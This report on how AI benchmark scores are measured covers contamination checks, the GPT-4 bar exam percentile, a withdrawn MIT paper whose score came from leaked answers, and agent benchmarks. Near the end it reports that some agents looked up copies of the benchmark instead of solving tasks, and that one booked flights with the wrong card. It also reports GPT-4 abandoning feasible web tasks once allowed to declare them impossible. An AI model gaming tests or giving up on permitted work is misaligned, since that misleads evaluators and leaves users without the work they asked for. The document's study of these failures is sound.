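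### How OpenAI looked for contamination

OpenAI also checked whether the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's pretraining data. The procedure had four steps:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the questions and the training data.
2. Pick three random strings of 50 characters from each question, or use the whole question if it is shorter.
3. Treat the question as contaminated if any of these strings occurs in the training data.
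4. Recalculate the score without the contaminated questions, and report the lower of the two results.

The share of contaminated questions was zero for the bar exam, 39% for the LSAT and 100% for GRE Writing, which left no clean questions for comparison. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, GPT-4 got 76% of the contaminated questions right and 60% of the clean ones. On the LSAT it did worse on the contaminated questions, getting 64% of them right compared with 84% of the clean ones. Since the differences went in both directions and were mostly small, OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the overall results.

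The check was too weak to fully support that conclusion. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* pointed out that it would miss a question whose names and numbers had been changed. If GPT-4 had seen altered copies of the supposedly clean questions, memory could have raised its score on both groups without the comparison revealing it. OpenAI acknowledged that the check could also raise false alarms. It searched for the text of questions, not their answers, so a match might mean only that the training data included a passage quoted in the exam.

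AI Snake Oil also tested GPT-4 on easy Codeforces problems from 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before September 5 but none from after September 12, close to the end of its training data. This didn't affect the rating in OpenAI's table, which was based on recent contests. But it showed that GPT-4 could do well on familiar problems and fail on new ones of the same kind. Researchers later tested for this by rewording questions.

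The bar exam result is better protected against contamination than most of the others. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot verify the claim of zero contamination, because only OpenAI can search the training data. But the essay questions date from July 2022, well after most of that data ended, and the multiple-choice questions came from an official practice exam that candidates have to buy.

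### How GPT-4 scored 297 on the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam is a two-day, 12-hour test that many American states use to license lawyers. Its 200 multiple-choice questions count for 200 points, its six essays count for 120, and two longer writing tasks based on a file of documents count for 80. A strong result in one part can make up for a weak one in another. Pass marks range from 260 to 273, and 270 is enough in most of these states.

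In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022), Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz found that GPT-3.5 could not yet pass the multiple-choice part and trailed human candidates by about 17%. They predicted that a model would pass within 18 months, and one did about three months later.

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), first published as a draft in March 2023, describes the test behind OpenAI's claim. Two of the four researchers worked for Casetext, a company that sold AI software to lawyers. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 68% for the average student and 49% for ChatGPT. The standard conversion gave GPT-4 a score of 157 points.

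For the written parts, the researchers split each task into its sub-questions and gave them to GPT-4 one at a time, because that produced more detailed answers. A law professor and a practising lawyer from the team then agreed on marks out of six. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 (70%) on both the essays and the longer tasks, which gave it 84 of 120 points and 56 of 80 points respectively. It lost marks for errors such as misidentifying who should inherit from an invalid trust.

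The total was 157 + 84 + 56 = 297. OpenAI's table gives 298, the total if the multiple-choice part is worth 158 points.

### One score and four percentiles

The draft mentioned the percentile only in a footnote, which said that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on a chart available online. OpenAI put "the top 10%" in the summary of its report. Illinois Tech's press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, added to the confusion by pairing the 90th percentile with a score of 75%, which was for the multiple-choice part alone. A Reuters story by Karen Sloan said that AI could outperform most law school graduates on the exam.

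Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the figure to its probable source. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, but Illinois published them for its own, similar exam until 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

Most new graduates sit the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. Repeaters tend to score much lower, so the median score on the February chart was only about 264, compared with 282 in July. Against the July candidates, GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile.

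The July group also includes people retaking the exam, about 23% of candidates nationally. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's position among first-time candidates, and then among those who passed.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
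| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Nobody publishes the distribution of scores for the last two rows, so he had to reconstruct it. He assumed the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is fully described by its average and its standard deviation, a measure of spread. First-time candidates average 143.8 points on the multiple-choice part. Examiners scale the written parts to match, so he doubled that figure to estimate an average total of 287.6.

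He worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and the share of first-time candidates who fail. If x is the pass mark, μ the average and z the number of standard deviations between them on a bell curve with that share of failures, then the standard deviation is

σ = (x − μ) / z

His results imply a standard deviation of about 34 points. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the average, or about 0.31 standard deviations, and 62% of a bell curve lies below that point. About 30% lies below the usual pass mark of 270, which is 17.6 points below the average. So of every 100 first-time candidates, about 62 score lower than GPT-4, and roughly 30 of those fail. The other 32 make up about 46% of the 70 who pass.

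This agrees with the 45th percentile in his table, within rounding. The paper's abstract gives the 48th instead, and most news reports repeated that figure. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* wrongly applied that figure to first-time candidates, which made GPT-4's performance look worse than the study had found.

The right percentile depends on the comparison. A claim to beat "90% of test-takers" suggests an ordinary sitting of the exam, so the July figure of 68% is the better one to use. Even the Reuters wording is true in a weak sense, since GPT-4 did outscore more than half of first-time candidates. The last row fits a comparison with qualified lawyers, but it is harsh by construction, because someone who scores exactly 270 beats about 30% of first-time candidates and nobody who passed. Lawyers also have little reason to aim far above the pass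 mark, since a higher score brings no further benefit.

The 15th percentile for writing is probably a little too low as an estimate of the rank among successful candidates. Martínez left out everyone with fewer than 135 points on the written parts, but some of those people would have passed thanks to good multiple-choice results.

OpenAI had reason to question GPT-4's bar exam percentile from the start. Half of the exam's points are for written work, but GPT-4 had done poorly on the AP English exams and no better than GPT-3.5 on GRE Writing. OpenAI should have looked more closely at the comparison group when the bar exam result rose by 80 percentile points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and the other writing scores stayed the same.

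### The multiple-choice rerun and the disputed essays

The multiple-choice score was reproducible. An online version of the same paper, *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, reports 50 runs with the original prompts and several randomness settings. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original score.

Other prompts made more difference. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer the question, it got 70.9% right, worth about 150 points. With several worked examples and the best settings from the earlier runs, it got 79.5%, or about 164 points. That improvement would move it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on this part of the exam. The prompt therefore mattered about as much as whether GPT-4 was compared with February or July candidates.

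The essay marks are harder to defend. Martínez found three ways in which the grading differed from that of a real bar exam:

- Official graders follow detailed guidelines for each question. The researchers compared GPT-4's work with sample "good" answers from Maryland, whose own scores are unknown.
- Official graders receive training in marking the exam. The researchers were legal experts but did not report any such training.
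- Official graders mark 30 trial essays without knowing who wrote them, and compare their marks until they are consistent. The researchers knew that they were grading GPT-4.

A small scoring error could change GPT-4's percentile a lot, because many candidates have similar scores. If its written work deserved nine points fewer, it would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th on those parts. The conversion from marks to points could also make its score too high or too low, because the published figures use a simple proportion, whereas examiners rescale written marks to match the multiple-choice results.

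Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not copy the official process. They said they had debated each score and tried to mark conservatively, and that other colleagues who saw samples gave equal or higher marks. They also published GPT-4's answers so readers could judge them, which OpenAI did not do for most of the exams in its table.

When the first version of the reanalysis appeared in May 2023, Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had discarded some high essay scores and had used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason addresses the objection that February candidates are an unusually weak group. OpenAI did not defend the figure in detail. It referred Live Science to an appendix that lists only who ran the exam, and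 it declined to comment for Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?*

The claim that GPT-4 passed is much better supported than the claimed percentile, and Martínez accepts it. With 297 points, GPT-4 could have lost 27 from its written work and still reached 270. Graders would have had to overrate that work by about 0.8 marks out of six on average for the pass to be a mistake. The improvement over GPT-3.5 also remains very large. Martínez puts the older model at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, far below OpenAI's estimate of the 10th, and GPT-4 at the 62nd.

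### The perfect score on MIT coursework

In June 2023, Zhang, Drori and colleagues made a more extreme claim in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*. They collected 4,550 questions from the assignments and exams of courses that MIT requires for its degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They reported that GPT-3.5 solved about a third of them and that GPT-4, with suitable prompts, solved every question in a test set that excluded questions with images.

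Three MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, became suspicious and read the test questions. They found that about 4% of the 288 questions could not be solved from the information given, for example because an earlier part of the problem was missing. A perfect score therefore had to result from the evaluation method.

The students found the fault in the code. The program first gave GPT-4 each question on its own. If the answer was marked wrong, it tried again with similar questions and their solutions as examples, and then with further prompting techniques. Some of the examples were almost identical to the question, so the prompt gave away the answer. Searching the training data would not have revealed this leak.

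GPT-4 also graded its own answers against the official solutions, and the program stopped as soon as GPT-4 marked one correct. The score was therefore closer to pass@k, which requires only one success in several tries, than to a student's exam mark. Any leniency in GPT-4's grading would have raised the score further.

Three of the paper's co-authors, all MIT professors, then said publicly that Drori had posted it without the consent of many of the team and that it should be withdrawn. It was withdrawn within weeks. GPT-4 still had a passing score on the bar exam after that claim was corrected, but this paper's headline result came from leaked answers and retries.

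### Later models on the same exams

Later models have far exceeded the 2023 pass marks. GPT-4 was much better than ChatGPT at the medical questions. *Comparing and assessing four AI chatbots' competence in economics* cites a 2023 study by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI, which found that GPT-4 exceeded the USMLE pass mark by more than 20 points. In August 2025 OpenEvidence, a company that makes an AI search tool for doctors, announced a score of 100% on USMLE questions. ChatGPT's borderline result is now only of historical interest, and the exam can no longer distinguish between the best models.

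On the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, Anthropic reported 85% for its Claude 3 Opus model in March 2024, nearly ten points above GPT-4's original score. Written law exams took longer, partly because they need expert graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of a Polish legal exam, argues that human examiners are still essential where marks depend on the quality of an argument. In 2025, professors at the University of Maryland's law school graded OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on eight of their own final exams and gave it marks from B to A+. These exams differed from the bar exam, but experienced graders marked them, and the results suggest that the weakness in legal writing Martínez saw in GPT-4 had largely gone within about two years.

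## Did the exam scores show memory or skill?

OpenAI's search for matching text could not rule out that GPT-4 owed some of its exam results to memory. Outside researchers couldn't search the training data, so they looked for signs of memory in the answers. Some compared the model's results on old and new problems. Others wrote a new version of an old test, changed the details of familiar questions or changed the rules of familiar tasks. A model that depends on memory should do worse on the new or changed questions. But scores would also fall if those questions were harder, so what the results show depends largely on how well the researchers controlled for difficulty.

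### Problems from before and after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date when most of its training data ends. GPT-4's was September 2021, and AI Snake Oil's informal check had found that it solved easy Codeforces problems from before that date but not later ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues ran a much larger test, with about 8,100 Codeforces problems, in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023). They also counted how often each problem's name appeared in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

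Among problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those with more copies online. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of copies was associated with 4.5% higher odds that its program passed a test. Among later problems, the number of copies made no difference. If programmers had copied the easier problems more often, the link should have persisted after the cutoff. On Project Euler, a set of mathematical puzzles, GPT-4 solved none of the 70 or so problems published after the cutoff. But it wasn't relying on memory alone, since on new Codeforces problems it still passed more tests when the problem was easy.

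In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark around this method, labelling 511 contest problems with their release dates so that evaluators can test each model only on problems newer than its training data. DeepSeek-Base-33B, an open-weight model, solved about 60% of the problems that the site LeetCode published in May 2023 and almost none of those from September, the month of the model's release. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its training cutoff. GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no sharp drop. On problems from another site, AtCoder, all the models' scores stayed fairly steady, so the leak probably involved LeetCode in particular.

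Newer problems might also be harder. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) gives a partial check, because it tracks GPT-4o's scores in four programming languages. The Java score dropped from 52.0% before the cutoff to 32.8% afterwards, and the Scala score from 35.8% to 21.6%. The scores in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, were low throughout and stayed fairly steady. Harder problems should have lowered all four scores, although the OCaml and Haskell scores had little room to fall.

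### A fresh copy of an old test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The problems need only basic arithmetic, and by mid-2024 the top models solved over 95% of them. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

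The checks on the new test's difficulty were unusually good. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five were right 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

The worst-affected models still scored 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K, which suggests they had partly memorised it. But even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

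Leading developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or their models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

### New names, new numbers and irrelevant details

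In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, then ran 25 models on them. Most models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical new version, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and for Llama3-8b, a much smaller model. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

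Mirzadeh and colleagues also stress how much scores varied between versions, but chance alone could produce the gaps they found. Gemma2-9B's best and worst results differed by more than 12 points and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. A model with an 80% chance of solving each question has a standard error of 4 points on a 100-question test, and the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically differ by about 18 points. The generally higher scores on the original questions are better evidence of contamination, although all 25 models answered the same 100 originals, which may happen to be slightly easier.

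The largest drops in score, up to 65%, came from adding one irrelevant clause. A problem about counting fruit, for example, might mention that five pieces are smaller than average, which doesn't affect the count. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) reports that harmless filler text changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so the extra length does not explain the drops. The models seem to have used the extra number because school problems rarely contain a number that doesn't matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. That conclusion is too broad, because some models' scores fell only slightly when just the names and numbers changed.

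### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks. In one, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 35 + 26 makes 62 instead of 61. In another, they worked with a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and in a third, they judged whether chess moves were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

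A model might fail such a task because it misunderstood the new rule. The researchers therefore added a simpler question about each rule, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did consistently and substantially worse under the new rules, but usually better than chance, so they had some general skill, and part of their success depended on the usual conditions.

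A model could learn a procedure that solves any new sum in base 10 but fails in other bases. This differs from remembering particular exam questions, and keeping the questions secret would not prevent it. People who have always used base 10 would also slow down and make mistakes in base 9, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself distinguish models from people. Researchers have since used puzzles to study similar questions about reasoning models.

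### The 2026 audit of MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law, and developers long used it to compare their models with human experts. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) used GPT-4o to reword about 100 MMLU questions from six subjects in two ways. One version was a plain paraphrase, and the other, called "indirect", described the people or things in the question instead of naming them.

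| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The headline drop of 7.0 points is for the indirect version. The drop was 19.8 points in both law and ethics, but only 2.1 in history. Reddy M and Karmakar take this as a sign that the models recognise familiar wording but lack transferable knowledge.

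The indirect version was probably harder, however, because a reader must first work out what the description refers to. The audit reports no check that people found the versions equally difficult, or that the correct answers were still correct after GPT-4o rewrote the questions. The 5.1-point drop for plain paraphrases is a fairer measure. Each subject result also rests on only about 16 questions. If GPT-4o spoiled three law questions that all six models had previously got right, that would account for almost the whole drop in law.

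The audit's figures are also inconsistent. Its results by subject imply an average drop of 11.5 points. The mismatch seems to come from the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the only two scores in the table that don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 96. If the results by subject are right, these two models averaged about 69% on the original questions, and GPT-4o may not have been as robust as the table suggests.

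DeepSeek-R1's 29.2% is suspicious too, since guessing would give 25% and the closely related R1-Zero did well on a difficult mathematics competition. The audit's explanation is an unusual kind of memorisation, but a fault in collecting or reading the answers is more likely. None of the six models was among the leaders by March 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of that time.

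The audit also reports that 72.5% of 513 questions showed signs of memorisation. For most models, many of these signs came from filling in a missing word. Language models learn to predict words from context, so they can often fill in a missing word in a sentence they have never seen.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrases more carefully in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They filtered the paraphrases automatically, and people who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that the two questions meant exactly the same thing. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 94.0% to 89.7% on GSM8K.

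Individual answers were less stable. In the worst case, the most common result across a question's paraphrases differed from the result on the original wording for more than 23% of questions. Models also solved paraphrases of questions they had originally got wrong, which memory of the originals can't explain. Some of what looks like contamination is therefore sensitivity to wording.

### How much a leak helps

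Contamination inflates scores on some tests more than others. In experiments published in 2026, researchers mixed copies of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, into a model's pretraining data and found that solutions become exponentially harder to memorise as they get longer. If a model had a 99% chance of recalling each token correctly, it would have about a 90% chance of reproducing a 10-token solution without error, but less than a 1% chance of reproducing a 500-token one. Memorisation is therefore more likely to inflate scores on a test like MMLU, whose answers are single letters, than on one that requires full solutions.

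How much a leaked question changes a score also depends on later training. Further pretraining on fresh data weakened the effect of the leak. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems could raise or lower the test score, depending on how much of the test had leaked earlier.

Outsiders may be able to spot some leaks by asking a model the same question repeatedly. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found that a contaminated model's answers to leaked questions tended to follow a single path, while its answers to other questions varied much more.

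Close paraphrases of test questions are harder to find in training data than copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of Olmo 3's published training data. They found at least one item that posed the same task in different words for 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked and for every exercise in MBPP, a basic programming benchmark. OpenAI's check for GPT-4, which looked for matching strings of 50 characters, would have caught fewer than 7% of the Codeforces paraphrases and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

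They then fine-tuned three small models on ordinary data plus reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The reworded questions appeared at the rate they had estimated for real training data. On the other half of the test, which the models had not seen in any form, they scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without the reworded questions. Scores on a related set of detective puzzles mostly stayed flat, although Olmo 3 was close to guessing on those. In a separate experiment with MBPP, a programming benchmark, the gain carried over to another programming benchmark.

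The models got better at a particular kind of exam, which lies between memorizing answers and gaining general skill. A held-out set in the same style would not show that the improvement was this narrow. This also limits what GSM1k can show, because it imitates GSM8K, and a model trained on many such imitations should do well on another.

### Human inconsistency and wrong answer keys

People also change their answers when the wording changes. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people agreed with themselves about 85% of the time when questions about values were reworded, and about 73% of the time when a personality question appeared twice. Opinions are less stable than knowledge of law or arithmetic, so these figures can't be used as a baseline for exams. But they are a reason to test people on the altered questions too, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k.

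Contamination raises scores, but errors in an answer key usually lower them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. For 16 of them, the official answer was wrong or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would therefore score about 84% on these questions, and a much higher score would be reason to suspect that a model had seen the key. The reviewers chose text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may be different in the rest of the exam.

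### Humanity's First Exam

By late 2026, the best models answered most simple questions correctly, and researchers had begun measuring how consistently they did so. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with one original and three close variants.

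Each of 18 models had six tries at every question. From these the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. These are the five best models:

| Model | One try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
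| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The average in the last column is 86%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, which means it failed a few questions almost every time and was dependable on the rest. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never solved and half from questions it solved only sometimes. In most groups with a failure, only one version was troublesome, so the models rarely lacked the underlying ability altogether.

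The scores don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The researchers work at Google and used a Gemini model as the grader, but OpenAI's models took the top two places, so there is no obvious bias towards Google's models.

The models' consistency also looks better when compared with the human results. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, a lower score than any of the five models in the table. Even that score is inflated, because the researchers had dropped questions that fewer than three of four people solved. Before those questions were dropped, people scored 80.3%. Nobody measured how consistently people answered the variants, but if their errors were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time.

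People did best on questions about images, where models did worst, and errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. More test-time compute helped little on these questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on images. Models also still relied on familiar material. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise.

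## Language models that act through tools

A model gives one answer to an exam question or puzzle, but an agent has to carry out a task, such as repairing a program or changing an airline booking, which usually takes many steps. Software called a harness runs each command the model writes and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes its next command.

### WebGPT, Toolformer and ReAct

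OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. It wrote one command at a time, such as to search for a phrase, follow a link, quote a passage or stop and answer. OpenAI trained it to imitate people who had used the same browser. In its best configuration, the model wrote 64 answers to each question and a reward model picked one. Raters preferred these answers to the ones those people wrote 56% of the time.

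Human demonstrations of tool use are expensive, but *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) needed only a handful for each tool. A model inserted possible calls to a calculator, search engine, calendar and other tools into ordinary text. The researchers kept the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict, and trained the model on them. For instance, in a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 people passed a test, dividing the two numbers helps to predict "29%". The trained model got 40% right on one set of school word problems, compared with 14% for GPT-3, which was about 26 times as large. But it could not use one tool's result as input to another.

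*ReAct* (2022) described a loop that many later agents use. The model writes a thought, then an action, and the software returns an observation. *ReAct* expands the agent's set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of language. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the text and can guide later actions.

In one example, a model had to find what device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was originally designed for. The model wrote that it should look up the Apple Remote, and searched Wikipedia for it. The search returned a passage that named a media program, Front Row. The model searched for "Front Row" and got an error message with a list of similar titles. It then wrote that it should try "Front Row (software)" from the list, and that search found an article that mentioned the keyboard's function keys. The model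 gave those as its answer.

In a text-based game of household chores, a model completed 71% of tasks with the best ReAct prompt, compared with 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. However, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced such gains to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test tasks, not to the content of the thoughts or their alternation with actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, affected performance. This weakens the claim that written thoughts improve planning, but the ReAct loop is still a practical way to connect a model to tools.

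In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its models. A developer lists the functions and the inputs each one needs, and the model returns a function's name and inputs in a fixed format. The developer's program then controls whether the function runs. This made tool use more dependable, because software no longer had to pick commands out of free text.

By then, many people had tried AutoGPT, an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023. The user typed a goal, and the program had GPT-4 divide it into subtasks, work on them with web searches and files, and choose what to do next. It became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within weeks. Users soon complained that it got stuck repeating the same steps and ran up large bills.

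### Why long tasks went wrong

If a task has n steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, its chance of getting them all right is pⁿ. Small differences in reliability matter a great deal when the task is long:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that looks nearly flawless in a short demonstration may therefore fail most of the time on a day's work. But the formula treats every error as fatal, and agents can notice and repair errors, as the model did when its search for Front Row failed. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the effective reliability of each step is

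1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and corrects 80% of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 99%. This raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from 36% to 82%. An agent can therefore become much better at long tasks by correcting more of its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

Early agents were poor at correcting their mistakes. The ReAct researchers reviewed their agent's wrong answers and attributed nearly half to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck in repeated steps. The formula for estimating success on a whole task from success on single steps also assumes that errors are independent. But a wrong assumption at the start can spoil everything that follows, and some steps are much harder than others. Measured success on whole tasks is therefore better evidence than the formula's estimate.

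### Agents and people on the same tasks

Researchers from Meta, Hugging Face and the AutoGPT project published GAIA, a set of 466 questions, in November 2023. Answering them requires steps such as searching the web or reading a spreadsheet, and each question has a short answer that software can check. Questions at the harder levels require more steps and more tools.

| Who answered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
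|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by hand | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, running GPT-4 | 14% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9% | 3% | 0% |

AutoGPT did slightly better than plain GPT-4 at the first level and slightly worse at the second, so the loop by itself added little. The human scores are somewhat inflated because they leave out questions that failed a quality check, but this effect is far too small to explain the gap between humans and the models.

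WebArena, which a team at Carnegie Mellon University released in July 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a site for sharing code. Software checks whether the agent achieved the requested result. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78% of a sample of 170, taking just under two minutes per task on average. When the researchers included a sentence in the prompt telling GPT-4 that it could declare a task impossible, it gave up on more than half of the feasible ones, and its score fell to 12%.

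τ-bench, the benchmark that introduced pass^k, tests agents in conversation. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while it changes orders or bookings. The benchmark then compares the company's database with the correct final state. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single tries at the shop tasks and 35% at the airline tasks. It solved fewer than 25% of the shop tasks on all eight tries. The benchmark has no human baseline, so these scores don't show how the agent compares with a company's staff.

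Agents improved quickly after that. In early 2025, OpenAI reported scores of 67% on GAIA for its research agent and 58% on WebArena for an agent that operates a browser. Agents are still inconsistent in 2026. Claude Opus 5, for example, solved some business tasks on some of its 20 tries but not on all of them.

### Cheap baselines and shortcuts

By 2024, designers were building elaborate agents in which a model criticised its own work or explored many possible solutions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that a focus on accuracy alone had made agents needlessly complex and expensive, and had misled researchers about what produced the gains. An agent can raise its score by retrying a task, so a fair comparison must report cost and include a simple system that spends a similar amount.

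They tested this on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. One baseline reran the model whenever its program failed the exercise's example tests, with a little more randomness each time. It was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than the baseline, and a third cost over 50 times as much. This puts the burden of proof on developers who credit a higher score to a clever design. It doesn't prove that complex designs never help, since HumanEval's exercises are short and come with tests that make retrying easy.

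Kapoor and colleagues also found that many agent benchmarks had no adequate held-out set, and some had none. An agent can exploit this without memorising any answers. The leading WebArena agent at the time, STeP, contained handwritten routines for particular tasks. To find a forum user's profile, for example, it added the user's name to a web address in a pattern that worked on that site but would fail if the site changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a held-out set that matches the generality of the claim, so a developer who says that an agent can use any website should test it on websites that its designers have never seen.

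Two of the researchers later led a large rerun of agents under common conditions, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025). Their standard harness ran tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, cut evaluation time from weeks to hours and removed common bugs. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each.

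Raising the reasoning effort lowered accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This contradicts the assumption that more reasoning reliably helps, but it doesn't show that more reasoning harms agents, since 36 coin tosses would give at least 21 heads about a fifth of the time.

The records of what the agents did were at least as informative as the scores. Some agents searched the web for a copy of the benchmark instead of solving the task, and others booked flights with the wrong credit card. The team also found that one τ-bench agent had real test tasks among the worked examples in its prompt, a leak like the one in the MIT coursework study. Kapoor and Stroebl published all the records, so outsiders can look for faults the team missed.

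### Devin in 2024

The start-up Cognition announced Devin on March 12, 2024, and called it "the first AI software engineer". Devin worked in its own computing environment with a command line, a code editor and a browser. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's chief executive, Wu (2024), wrote that it could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions", learn over time and fix its mistakes. In a post on X, Cognition (2024) said that Devin had passed practical job interviews at leading AI companies, which it did not name, and had completed paid jobs on the freelancing website Upwork.

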